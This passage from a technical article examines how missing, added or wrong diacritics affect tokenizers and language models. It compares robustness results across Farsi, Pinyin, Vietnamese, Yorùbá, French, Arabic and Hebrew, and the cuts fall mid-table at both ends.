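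| Turkish typed on an English keyboard | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.30 | 0.64 |
| English with decorative diacritics | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.69 | 0.38 |

The two keyboard rows are the closest to ordinary diacritic stripping. Turkish speakers without a Turkish keyboard type *s* for *ş*, and the models lose relatively little accuracy. They lose far more when vowel marks are added to Farsi, although the marks are correct and make the pronunciation clearer, and more still when English words are covered in meaningless accents. The pattern fits Altıntaş and colleagues' explanation that tokenizers trained on unmarked text handle marks poorly. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the models' training data contained plenty of carelessly typed Turkish and Italian but very little vowel-marked Farsi.

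ByT5's byte-level design gave it no advantage on Farsi with vowel marks. Its drop was 0.42, almost exactly the average and identical to that of the GPT-2 tokenizer, whose pre-tokenization rule separates every vowel sign from its letter. So neither that separation nor fragmentation in general can be the main cause of the loss. ByT5 did much better than average on ordinary English spelling mistakes, with a drop of 0.06 against 0.14. Reading bytes seems to help when only a letter of a word is wrong, but the model still has to learn what an unfamiliar mark means.

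TokenMonster was the most robust tokenizer on vowel-marked Farsi, with a drop of 0.21. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens comes entirely from English text, so it breaks Farsi into tiny pieces, 7.74 tokens per word. ByT5 uses 7.72, yet its drop is twice as large. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster benefits from consistency, because it limits the number of ways the same word can be split. But the model with TokenMonster also started from a lower score. It answered 70% of the original Farsi questions correctly, compared with 80% for the model with multilingual BERT's tokenizer. With vowel marks, both scored about 55%.

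Fertility does not predict these results either. XGLM's tokenizer has the lowest fertility in Farsi, at 1.36 tokens per word, but its drop of 0.44 is slightly worse than average. Lopardo and colleagues compared 29 measures of tokenizer quality with the performance of 159 models on standard benchmarks in nine languages. None of the measures, including fertility, reliably predicted performance across models, tasks and languages. In Arabic, GPT-4o's performance stays fairly stable on fully vowelled text, even though its tokenizer splits that text into many pieces (see the section on Arabic and Hebrew).

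### Why Pinyin works better with tones

Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, uses tone marks to distinguish syllables such as *mā* ("mother"), *má* ("hemp"), *mǎ* ("horse") and *mà* ("to scold"), which are all spelled *ma* without them. Omitting the marks reduces about 1,300 distinct syllables to about 400, so toneless Pinyin merges a large part of the vocabulary.

The version with tones did better with 13 of the 14 tokenizers, even though letters such as *ǎ* are rarer than *a*, which suggests that fragmentation was not the main problem. ByT5 was the exception, with a drop of 0.46 either way. The marks probably supply information that makes up for the extra tokens. Toned Pinyin also tends to appear in dictionaries and textbooks next to the characters it stands for, which may have helped the models learn it.

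However, the gap of 0.11 in the drop is small, amounting to about four answers on 40 questions. Other details can easily shift the score by a similar amount. In the same benchmark, the toneless version had a space after every syllable, which should have made it easier to read, but the average drop fell from 0.60 to 0.53 when the annotators removed the spaces.

### Does tokenizer design matter more than scale?

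Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design is the main factor in robustness, ahead of model size, training time and data. Their best evidence comes from three models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer and the same training data, but with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average drop over all kinds of change was 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 respectively, and for added marks in Farsi and Pinyin it was 0.48, 0.54 and 0.49. Average accuracy on the original questions rose from 0.78 to 0.93 as the models grew, but the largest model still lost about the same share of its correct answers as the smaller ones when marks were added.

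This shows that scale alone did little within that range, but not that the choice of tokenizer has a larger effect. The average drop is 0.17 for TokenMonster. For the other 13 tokenizers it lies between 0.22 and 0.27, a spread about as wide as the one between the three model sizes.

For diacritics, chance explains much of the variation between tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the billion-parameter Llama-3.2 version three times from different random starting values, and the drop on added marks was 0.44, 0.54 and 0.56. Twelve of the 14 tokenizers fall between 0.42 and 0.55. In a separate run, they trained four of the versions on the same text instead of the same number of tokens. The drops were then 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 and 0.45, and Llama-3.2, which had ranked worst of all 14, was in the middle. With only 40 base questions per language, one answer shifts the Farsi drop by about 0.03.

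The same kinds of text are also hard for all 14 tokenizers. The smallest drop on toneless Pinyin, 0.46, is larger than the largest drop on wrong Italian accents, 0.30. The written form therefore predicts the loss much better than the tokenizer does. The published scores are averages for each kind of change, so they don't show whether the models also miss the same individual questions.

All 14 models learned from the same web text, in which Pinyin is rare, as Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment can therefore compare tokenizers, but it cannot show whether a better tokenizer would help more than adding a few million sentences of Pinyin or vowel-marked Farsi to the training data.

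Other work suggests that training can change robustness without changing the vocabulary. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports on a very small model trained on randomly varied splits of the same words. Its accuracy on TokSuite questions with randomly varied splits was 0.35, against 0.30 for a model with ordinary training. On questions with the usual splits, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.36 against 0.37. These scores are not far above guessing and cover all kinds of questions together, so they are weak evidence about diacritics.

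### Larger models from industry

An appendix to the TokSuite paper applies the benchmark to existing models, which had far more training than the 14 experimental ones. Altıntaş and colleagues read the results as further evidence that size matters little, since the average drop hardly changes within most model families. The column for added marks in Farsi and Pinyin looks different. Alibaba's Qwen3 models share one tokenizer, which makes them the best comparison:

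| Qwen3 base model | Drop with added marks | Accuracy on original Farsi | Accuracy on original Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.7B | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 4B | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 8B | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The 14B model lost about half as much as the smallest one, even though it had more correct answers to lose. A 30B model in the same family dropped by 0.33, but it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. The drop for Google's Gemma-2 also shrank with size, from 0.40 at 2 billion parameters to 0.31 at 9 billion. The 2-billion version's drop also fell to 0.31 after further training to follow instructions, with no change in size or tokenizer.

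Meta's Llama models seem to contradict this, because their drops grew with size, from 0.22 at 1 billion parameters to 0.36 at 3 billion and 0.47 at 8 billion. But the smallest model's low drop is not a sign of robustness. It answered only 45% of the original Farsi questions correctly, against 72% for the largest, so it was already close to guessing and could not lose much more.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. Models within a family can also differ in training time and data, and the smaller Qwen3 models learned partly from the outputs of larger ones. Still, two Qwen3 models with the same tokenizer had drops of 0.44 and 0.23, which is hard to explain if the tokenizer alone determines how well a model handles diacritics. A reasonable interpretation is that the tokenizer makes marked text harder or easier to learn, and that enough capacity and varied training data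 can make up for much of the difficulty.

BLT-1B, which reads bytes and groups them into longer units, did no better at this scale, with a drop of 0.49 on added marks. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that such models still learn from their training data how to divide text, so they may also struggle with unfamiliar forms.

### What marks cost in African languages

Even a model that understands marked text perfectly has to process all its tokens. Providers usually charge by the token, and the context window limits how many a model can hold at once. Somide compared 20 African languages with English. On GPT-5's tokenizer, their median fertility was 1.88 times that of English, but the ratio was 7.4 for Amharic, which has its own script, and 8.92 for Bambara in N'Ko, a West African alphabet. At that last ratio, a context window holds only about 11% as much text as it does in English. Google's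 Gemma 4 tokenizer had the lowest average ratio, 2.38, compared with 3.31 for OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer.

These ratios don't isolate the effect of diacritics on token counts. N'Ko and Amharic text, for instance, splits into many tokens mainly because tokenizers have few tokens for their scripts. To measure the effect of the marks, a researcher would have to tokenize each sentence with and without them.

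For a byte-level model, the sentence about the father's car, *Bàbá mi ní ọkọ̀ ńlá*, is 29 bytes long in NFC, and the unmarked version, *Baba mi ni oko nla*, is 18. The marks make it 61% longer. In NFD the marked version takes 34 bytes, 89% more than the unmarked one. With a BPE tokenizer, the difference depends on which marked letters and words are in the vocabulary, and it could be smaller or larger. If the marks add tokens and a service charges by the token, a Yorùbá writer who types every mark pays more for the same sentence than one who leaves them all out.

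## Yorùbá and Vietnamese, where dropped marks merge words

Vietnamese has six tones. Writers leave the level tone unmarked and show the other five with an acute accent, a grave accent, a hook, a tilde or a dot below. Other marks form separate letters, namely the vowels *ă*, *â*, *ê*, *ô*, *ơ* and *ư* and the consonant *đ*. Stripping the marks removes both kinds, so *bán* ("sell"), *bắn* ("shoot"), *bàn* ("table"), *bạn* ("friend" or "you"), *bận* ("busy") and *bẩn* ("dirty") all become *ban*. *Tôi muốn bán bàn*, "I want to sell a table", becomes *toi muon ban ban*, which can also mean "I want to shoot you".

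Yorùbá loses tone marks and underdots in the same way, so the five nouns in the earlier table all become *oko*. Marks take extra effort to type in both languages. Many Vietnamese writers use Telex, a typing method that builds marks from additional letters. *Đường* ("road") takes nine keystrokes, *dduwowngf*, while *duong* takes five. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (Ha, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists missing diacritics among the common features of online text written by users, along with abbreviations such as *ko* for *không* ("not"). In the paper's largest set of social media comments, about 8.5% contained no diacritics, compared with under 1% in every other dataset. Some of those comments may have been very short or in English.

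*The Challenge of Diacritics in Yorùbá Embeddings* (Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki, 2020) gives two reasons for omitting diacritics, besides the keyboard problems described earlier. Full marking is fairly recent, and a dictionary from 1913 has far fewer marks than modern ones. Marks can also make text harder to find. The paper cites a 2014 study of four search engines in which queries without diacritics returned more relevant results. Some writers have argued for dropping the marks in electronic text.

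### Measuring the ambiguity of a stripped word

LexDif, the measure introduced earlier, counts how many marked words share an unmarked spelling. It gives a rare reading as much weight as a common one. Conditional entropy takes the probabilities into account. For a stripped spelling *s* that could stand for several marked words *w*, it is

H(W | S = s) = −Σ p(w | s) log₂ p(w | s)

The result, in bits, is 0 if only one reading is possible and 1 if two are equally likely. If one of two readings accounts for 99% of cases, it is 0.08, although LexDif would still count two words. Averaging over all spellings, weighted by how often each occurs, gives H(W | S), the ambiguity of a whole corpus after stripping.

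Suppose, with invented numbers, that *oko* means "farm" in 70% of cases, "husband" in 20% and "vehicle" in 10%. Its entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.16 bits. Now suppose that a word about driving sometimes appears nearby, mostly when *oko* means "vehicle". In 1,000 occurrences, the counts might be:

| Reading | All occurrences | Near a driving word | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
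| farm | 700 | 7 | 693 |
| husband | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| vehicle | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 97 | 903 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Best guess is right | 70% | 82% | 77% |

This one clue lowers the average entropy to 0.097 × 0.84 + 0.903 × 0.89, or 0.88 bits. A reader who always picks the most likely meaning is right in 773 cases instead of 700. Real sentences contain many clues, and each can lower the entropy further. A particular context can raise it, for instance by making "husband" and "vehicle" equally likely, but context never raises the average.

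Entropy limits how well any reader, human or machine, can recover the original word, but many tasks don't require recovering it. A program that sorts student comments by topic only needs to tell apart readings that would change the topic. A model may also do badly on stripped text even when the meaning is clear, because it has rarely seen words in that form. The experiments on Vietnamese and Yorùbá help separate this unfamiliarity from a loss of information.

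### Four Vietnamese classifiers

Ha and colleagues tested four "decision models", which choose from a list of labels instead of writing free text. JEV is a commercial service from TypeSafe AI. The other three, LAYA, GLiNER and Quyet, are open models with about 300 million parameters each. None was trained on the test tasks. The tests covered 13 settings from 12 Vietnamese datasets, but Quyet could not run on one with 28 labels because it accepts at most ten.

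The score is macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. For each class, F1 combines precision (how often the model is correct when it assigns that label) and recall (the share of the class's texts that it finds). Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores, with every class weighted equally, so a model that gives almost every text the same label scores badly even if that label is common. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when the researchers removed all diacritics, including the stroke of *đ*.

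| Task (dataset) | LAYA | GLiNER | Quyet | JEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, education posts (NEU-ESC) | −9.9 | −12.7 | −9.7 | −2.5 |
| Topic, student feedback (UIT-VSFC) | −27.1 | −46.6 | −29.4 | −13.2 |
| Emotion, social media (UIT-VSMEC) | −15.9 | −0.6 | −26.4 | −18.6 |
| Hate speech, social media (ViHSD) | −8.5 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −16.1 |
| Toxic comments (UIT-ViCTSD) | −2.8 | −3.8 | −15.8 | −8.2 |
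| Customer complaints (UIT-ViOCD) | +1.9 | −25.4 | −24.8 | −11.5 |
| Sentiment, student feedback (UIT-VSFC) | −13.4 | −34.1 | −14.6 | −12.4 |
| Intent, flight queries (PhoATIS) | −19.3 | −22.5 | not tested | −12.0 |
| Intent, medical questions (ViMQ) | −12.5 | −22.0 | −5.1 | −4.9 |
| Inference, open domain (ViNLI) | −21.8 | −11.6 | −12.6 | −6.1 |
| Inference, adversarial (ViANLI) | −4.7 | −2.5 | −5.7 | −8.0 |
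| Inference, medical (ViMedNLI) | −19.1 | −4.7 | −11.2 | −9.2 |
| Inference, general (vnNLI) | −31.6 | −12.9 | −24.5 | −3.5 |
| Mean of the 12 shared settings | −13.8 | −14.8 | −15.5 | −9.5 |

In the inference tasks, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Scores fell in 47 of the 48 comparisons that all four models share. JEV's average dropped from 69.4 to 59.9, a loss of about 14%. The open models started lower and lost a larger share of their scores, 29% for Quyet, 31% for LAYA and 47% for GLiNER.

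Some of the small losses are misleading. GLiNER lost little in the hate speech test because its score was already 6 out of 100 on the original comments, 6,678 of 6,680 of which it had labelled as hate. In the emotion test, it labelled 692 of 693 posts "other". Where its original score was higher, removing diacritics often pushed it towards a single label. On student feedback without diacritics, it assigned the topic "others" to 3,164 of 3,166 comments.

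Only JEV started with a usable hate speech score, and that score fell from about 60 to 44. JEV lost more only on the emotion task. Both datasets come from social media, where posts are often short and so offer little context for working out what an unmarked word means.

Lost information explains only part of the drop in scores on general inference (vnNLI). All models received the same stripped sentences, and JEV still scored about 82, so the sentences kept most of the information the task needs. LAYA lost nine times as many points as JEV, so most of its loss must come from how it handles unmarked Vietnamese. A model trained on more such text might avoid that loss.

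### Are missing marks worse than typing errors?

Ha and colleagues also tested slang abbreviations and simulated typing errors. Average losses were 0.5 to 1.1 points for slang and 2.9 to 4.5 for typing errors, far below the 9.5 to 15.5 for stripping. But the tests changed very different amounts of text. Stripping altered 18.3% of all characters, the typing errors 4.9% and slang 2.1%. Dividing each loss by the percentage of characters changed gives a fairer comparison:

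| Model | Points lost per 1% of characters, stripping | Points lost per 1% of characters, typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GLiNER | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Quyet | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| JEV | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Missing marks and typing errors do about equal damage per changed character. If every dataset gets the same weight, as in the average scores, the shares of changed characters rise to 20.0% for missing marks and 5.9% for typing errors. This shifts the comparison slightly towards stripping, but the two remain close. The large total loss therefore reflects how many marks Vietnamese has and doesn't show that each mark is especially important.

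The division is only a rough correction because it assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of changed characters. Stripping the marks from *đường* changes three letters but damages only one word. The typing errors also included some missing diacritics. In the inference tasks, the typing errors affected only one of the two sentences, and the generator did not change common negation words such as *không*. A better experiment would compare removing marks from 5%, 10% and 20% of words with putting wrong letters into the same shares of words.

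### Translating from and into Yorùbá

Translating Yorùbá into English directly tests whether context can replace the marks, because the system has to choose one meaning for each word. In *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation*, Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues (2021) collected 20,100 sentence pairs from news, talks, proverbs and other sources, with carefully checked diacritics. They combined the training portion with much larger religious texts: the Bible and JW300, a collection from Jehovah's Witnesses publications. They trained most of their systems twice, once with marked Yorùbá as input and once with the marks removed.

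| Training data | BLEU, marked Yorùbá | BLEU, stripped Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| Bible only | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| JW300 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| JW300 and Bible | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| JW300 and Bible, then the new collection | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| All three together | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| mT5, then the new collection | 16.3 | 16.3 |

The researchers suggest that marks help when all the training text is religious and the test text is not, because the system then has less relevant context to learn from. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is a difference of 0.3 BLEU, and each score has a margin of error of the same size. The largest difference, 0.7, is in favour of the stripped text. For these systems, context seems to have supplied nearly all the information the marks would have added. But the scores are low by current standards, and a weak translator makes so many other mistakes that a few misread words may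 barely affect the score.

Systems that translate into Yorùbá have to produce the marks themselves. When Adelani and colleagues tested Google Translate in 2021, its Yorùbá output lacked many diacritics and had a BLEU score of 3.7. The same translations scored 10.6 after a program restored the marks. BLEU counts *oko* as completely wrong if the reference has *ọkọ̀*, so it can exaggerate how much missing marks affect a reader's understanding.

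Native speakers judged the translations differently. *Natural language processing for African languages* reports that four speakers rated 100 sentences from each system on a scale of 1 to 5. Google's output scored 3.69 for conveying the meaning, compared with 3.12 and 3.58 for the two systems trained on marked text. It scored 1.74 for diacritics, compared with 4.91 and 4.90, and was also rated less fluent. Readers could evidently understand much of the unmarked text but did not consider it well-written Yorùbá.

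### Names, dates and a model trained on only one written form

Named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organizations in a text, and often dates. In *Robust Yorùbá Named Entity Recognition through Simple Mixed Training*, Adebambo trained XLM-R, a multilingual model Facebook released in 2019, to do this on marked Yorùbá. Its F1, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.832 on marked test sentences and fell to 0.584 when Adebambo removed the marks from the same sentences. Scores fell most for dates and people's names. Inserting common Nigerian English words, such as *abeg* ("please"), barely changed the overall score, which was 0.834.

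Nearly all of the 0.25 drop came from the model's lack of training on stripped text, rather than from the loss of information the task requires. A second version of the model, whose training data also included a stripped copy of every sentence, scored 0.842 on the same stripped sentences. The result comes from one model and a single training run, though a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The section on normalizing text and training on several written forms covers adding stripped copies as a remedy.

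### Why unmarked word embeddings scored better

Results from Adewumi and colleagues seem to contradict the idea that diacritics are useful. They studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. They used word2vec, an older method that gives each spelling a single list, whatever sentence it appears in. They trained one set of embeddings on the Yorùbá Wikipedia and another on the same text without diacritics, then compared the word similarities in each set with human judgements. The rank correlation, which is 100 for perfect agreement on the order, was 24 for the original text and 90 for the stripped text. With a variant that also uses parts of words, the scores were 45 and 60 respectively.

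In theory, stripping diacritics should hurt this kind of model more than any other. Without its marks, *iya* can mean "mother" or "affliction", and the model has to represent both with a single list of numbers. The likely explanation for the result is that the original Wikipedia text was not properly marked. Adewumi and colleagues say that diacritics varied between articles, and the passage they print about the planet Jupiter has hardly any. Stripping reduced the number of distinct spellings by only 2%, from 275,356 to 269,915. In Orife's much better-marked corpus, about a third of the stripped spellings stood for more than one marked word, so the vocabulary of a fully marked Wikipedia should have shrunk much more.

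The experiment therefore compared inconsistent marks with no marks at all. In the original text, examples of the same word were split among several spellings, and removing the marks merged them. Another comparison in the same paper supports this reading. Embeddings from a smaller, more reliably marked collection in *Massive vs. Curated Word Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages* (2019) scored 38, better than those from the original Wikipedia text.

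The test is also weak. The published scores use marked test words, most of which cannot occur in a stripped vocabulary. If the software skipped missing words, as such tools normally do, it scored only the pairs without any marks. The scores of 90 and 60 are consistent with this, because with five pairs and no ties a rank correlation can only be a multiple of 10. Adewumi and colleagues report that the stripped version also did better when they removed the marks from the test words, but both scores were lower and they don't give the figures. On a second test, of word analogies, every version trained on Wikipedia scored less than 1%.

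Scores can also improve because the task has become easier. *Tone in Yoruba ASR* (Olusanya, 2026) compared three speech recognizers on about six hours of recordings, using transcripts with and without tone marks. OpenAI's Whisper-small had a word error rate of 65.7% with tone marks and 37.9% without them, and the other two recognizers showed similar gaps. Without tone marks, *bá* ("catch up with"), *ba* ("roost") and *bà* ("perch") are all spelled *ba*, so confusing them doesn't count as an error.

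These results are compatible. A model trained on marked text does badly when given stripped text, as in Adebambo's first test. A model trained on stripped text can do well on it, as in the translation tests, provided that context makes the meaning clear and the output doesn't have to be in Yorùbá. For a word2vec model trained on a badly marked corpus, the gain from consistent spelling may outweigh the loss from merging words. These results don't justify stripping a corpus whose marks are correct.

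### French as a contrast, with general-purpose models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Ha and colleagues include five general-purpose models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but quote their scores from earlier work on ordinary marked text. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) tests large language models on sentences that people rewrote in six regional varieties. It found that good results in standard Vietnamese don't guarantee reliable results in other varieties. But dialects change the words themselves, so this provides little evidence about missing marks. These studies don't establish whether a current assistant would lose 10 or 15 points on stripped Vietnamese, or none.

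*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of missing diacritics in French. The researchers gave six models multiple-choice questions from seven tasks, ranging from mathematics to product reviews. Three were Qwen3 models from Alibaba and three were Gemma-3 models from Google, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers made a lightly and a more heavily edited version by removing diacritics, removing apostrophes or adding typing errors. The heavier edits affected about 10% of words for diacritics and typing errors, and 5% for apostrophes.

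Besides accuracy, they measured whether a model's answer probabilities are reliable. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the ideal ones, 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Both are averaged over all questions, and lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into ten groups by the model's confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

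Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The Brier score is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26, and the NLL is 0.51. If a missing accent changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the model still picks the right answer, so accuracy stays the same. But the Brier score rises to 0.49 and the NLL to 0.80, because the model has come close to choosing a wrong option.

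The arrows in the table go from the original questions to the heavily edited ones and combine all three types of edit. The last column is the average for diacritics alone, on 1,120 questions per model.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | NLL | ECE (%) | Accuracy change, diacritics only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 → 72.2 | 0.370 → 0.388 | 0.654 → 0.681 | 4.7 → 5.6 | −0.6 |
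| Qwen3-14B | 78.4 → 77.1 | 0.314 → 0.323 | 0.571 → 0.589 | 6.5 → 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 → 80.0 | 0.276 → 0.289 | 0.506 → 0.529 | 3.8 → 4.6 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4 → 61.1 | 0.597 → 0.608 | 1.123 → 1.130 | 24.0 → 24.2 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9 → 74.7 | 0.394 → 0.407 | 0.789 → 0.806 | 16.4 → 16.8 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7 → 78.0 | 0.368 → 0.379 | 0.873 → 0.897 | 16.4 → 16.6 | −0.1 |

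Missing diacritics lowered these models' scores by less than one point, while typing errors in the same share of words lowered them by 0.9 to 4.0 points. A French word is usually still easy to recognize without its accent, but less so with a wrong letter. The Brier score and NLL worsened for every model, but the change was statistically significant only for the Qwen3 models after correction for multiple comparisons. ECE showed no clear pattern.

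The two experiments make the real difference between French and Vietnamese look larger than it is. Yu and colleagues changed at most about one word in ten, whereas Ha and colleagues removed every mark. The French test also left out the words that are most ambiguous without an accent, such as *où* ("where"), *dès* ("from") and *sûr* ("sure"), and the French models are much larger than the three open Vietnamese classifiers. A fair comparison would test the same model in both languages on text with every mark removed.

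### When the average hides changed answers

The small changes in French accuracy don't mean that nearly all answers stayed the same. An edit can turn right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones, and accuracy only records the difference:

change in accuracy = share of answers that become right − share that become wrong

Both studies compared individual answers. The Vietnamese rows are for full stripping, and the French rows again combine the three kinds of heavy edit.

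| Model | Answers that changed (%) | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese: LAYA | 54.3 | 28.0 | 12.2 | −15.8 |
| Vietnamese: GLiNER | 19.8 | 12.3 | 3.3 | −9.0 |
| Vietnamese: Quyet | 40.6 | 23.3 | 8.1 | −15.2 |
| Vietnamese: JEV | 19.6 | 11.7 | 4.2 | −7.5 |
| French: Qwen3-8B | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| French: Qwen3-14B | 4.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
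| French: Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| French: Gemma-3-4B | 11.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | −1.3 |
| French: Gemma-3-12B | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| French: Gemma-3-27B | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 | −0.6 |

The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. JEV gave a different label to about one Vietnamese text in five, so the same comment will often get different results with and without its marks. Gemma-3-27B lost only 0.6 points of accuracy but changed more than 5% of its answers. Other small edits have a similar effect. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) swapped commonly confused English words in science questions and found almost no change in average accuracy, although about fifty answers per model changed.

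A model can give more correct answers without understanding the text better. LAYA's score for recognizing customer complaints rose by 9.6 points when Ha and colleagues added typing errors. It had labeled 480 of the 549 original texts "not a complaint", although only 270 of them belonged in that category. With typing errors, it gave that answer 291 times. The errors had weakened a bias toward "not a complaint" that happened to be wrong for this dataset.

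An average over a whole dataset can also hide a large drop in accuracy on a small group of inputs. Slang abbreviations reduced LAYA's average score by only 0.5 points. But Ha and colleagues also looked at 194 inference questions in which the only change was an abbreviation of *không* ("not"), such as *ko* or *k*. LAYA's accuracy on these fell from 67% to 45%, and JEV's from 83% to 78%.

In French, most answers that changed from right to wrong had been close decisions. Yu and colleagues ranked each model's correct answers by the gap in probability between its first and second choices. With heavy edits, the quarter with the smallest gaps accounted for 63% to 94% of the new errors. When asked to divide 30,000 by 10 twice, Qwen3-14B still gave the correct answer, 300, after two words had lost their accents. It chose a different answer when one more *divisé* ("divided") became *divise*.

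## Arabic and Hebrew, where vowel marks are usually absent

Arabic and Hebrew news articles normally omit vowel marks, whereas a Vietnamese article without diacritics would look wrong to its readers. Models so learn Arabic and Hebrew mostly from unmarked text, and fully marked text is less common in their training data. Adding vowel marks to Arabic can therefore show how models handle a spelling change that adds information instead of removing it.

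### Writing without short vowels

Arabic and Hebrew are written in abjads, scripts whose letters stand mainly for consonants. Arabic letters also show long vowels, but a short vowel needs a mark. The letters كاتب, which stand for *k*, long *ā*, *t* and *b*, can be read as *kātib*, "writer", with a short *i* between the last two consonants, or as *kātab*, "he corresponded", with a short *a*.

*Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate marks that identify a word. Other marks show only a word's grammatical role. *Kātibu* is "the writer" as the subject of a sentence, *kātibun* is "a writer" as the subject, and *kātibin* is "a writer" after a preposition. A reader who gets one of these endings wrong still has the right word, and the rest of the sentence usually makes the role clear. Many spoken dialects hardly use the endings. *SHAMS* (2026), a pronunciation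 test for Levantine Arabic, does not score *-un* and *-in* because they are almost absent from its reference transcriptions.

Hebrew ספר has three letters, for *s*, *p* or *f*, and *r*. Kolani, Melichov and colleagues (2025), in *Phonikud*, give four readings, which are the first four rows of this table:

| Reading | With vowel marks | Everyday spelling |
|---|---|---|
| *sefer*, "book" | סֵפֶר | ספר |
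| *sapar*, "barber" | סַפָּר | ספר |
| *safar*, "he counted" | סָפַר | ספר |
| *sfar*, "suburb" | סְפָר | ספר |
| *siper*, "he told" | סִפֵּר | סיפר |

Hebrew also attaches prepositions, the article and some possessives to the word, so a reader may have to work out where the parts divide. *MenakBERT* (Cohen, Gidron and Pinto, 2024) lists four readings of בצלם: "in their shade", "in one's image", "their onion" and "on the photographer". Even full marking leaves some words ambiguous, because it doesn't show stress. According to Kolani and colleagues, בִּירָה means "beer" when stressed on the first syllable and "capital city" when stressed on the second.

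### Full and defective Hebrew spelling

The last row of the table shows why Hebrew has two spelling systems. Defective spelling relies on the marks to show vowels. Full spelling, which most modern unmarked text uses, adds the letters *vav* (ו) and *yod* (י) as vowel signs where they help. The extra *yod* in סיפר separates "he told" from "book", but full spelling doesn't help with the other four words.

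Much marked text uses defective spelling, so removing its marks doesn't produce the Hebrew that people normally write. Gorman and Pinter had ChatGPT add vowel marks to a news report in February 2025, and it mixed the two systems by also dropping the *vav* from מדובר (*medubar*, "this concerns"). The shorter spelling is correct with the right marks, but stripping them later leaves מדבר, which a reader would take for *medaber* ("speaks") or *midbar* ("desert"). An unmarked Hebrew test set made from marked books therefore differs from ordinary typing, as Vietnamese *đuong* does.

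### How much Arabic text has marks

The amount of marking in Arabic depends on the kind of text. Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild*, studied six kinds, for which Inoue and colleagues give these figures:

| Kind of text | Words with at least one mark (%) | Marks per marked word | Lines with at least one mark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 82.6 | 3.2 | 81.4 |
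| Poetry | 53.8 | 2.1 | 81.2 |
| Novels | 5.6 | 1.4 | 50.8 |
| ChatGPT output | 5.3 | 1.9 | 58.1 |
| United Nations documents | 1.4 | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| News | 1.3 | 1.1 | 13.9 |

In news, about one word in 77 has a mark, and it usually has only one.

Marked text can be even rarer in training data, because filters designed for ordinary text reject it. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a recent family of Arabic models, describes two such cases. One filter checked that a document contained enough common function words, but its word list had no vowel marks, so it missed those words in fully marked text and rejected 56% of a collection of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad. Another filter counted sentences and removed 34% of a marked corpus, because its classical passages had no sentence-ending punctuation. Adjusting the rules for that corpus reduced the share removed to 0.27%. But the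 group of datasets that includes vowel-marking exercises made up only 0.3% of the main training stage.

### The same questions unmarked, as found and fully marked

Inoue and colleagues measured how marking affects nine models. Five are built mainly for Arabic (AceGPT-v2, ALLaM, Fanar, Jais Chat and Jais 2 Chat), three are multilingual models with 8 billion parameters each, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models answered multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks:

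- ArabicMMLU has 14,455 questions from school exams.
- ArabCulture has 3,482 questions about everyday life in 13 Arab countries.
- AraTrust has 522 questions about trustworthiness.

Each question came in three versions: one without vowel marks, the original text, and one in which a program had marked nearly every word. The English instructions were the same for all three.

The accuracy figures below weight the three benchmarks equally. The token counts come from a separate collection of words that writers had at least partly marked, so the middle number is the token count for a partly marked word, not for typical text.

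| Model | Tokens per word: unmarked → partly → fully marked | Accuracy, unmarked (%) | Accuracy, as found (%) | Accuracy, fully marked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT-v2 | 2.6 → 4.2 → 5.8 | 53.8 | 53.9 | 46.4 |
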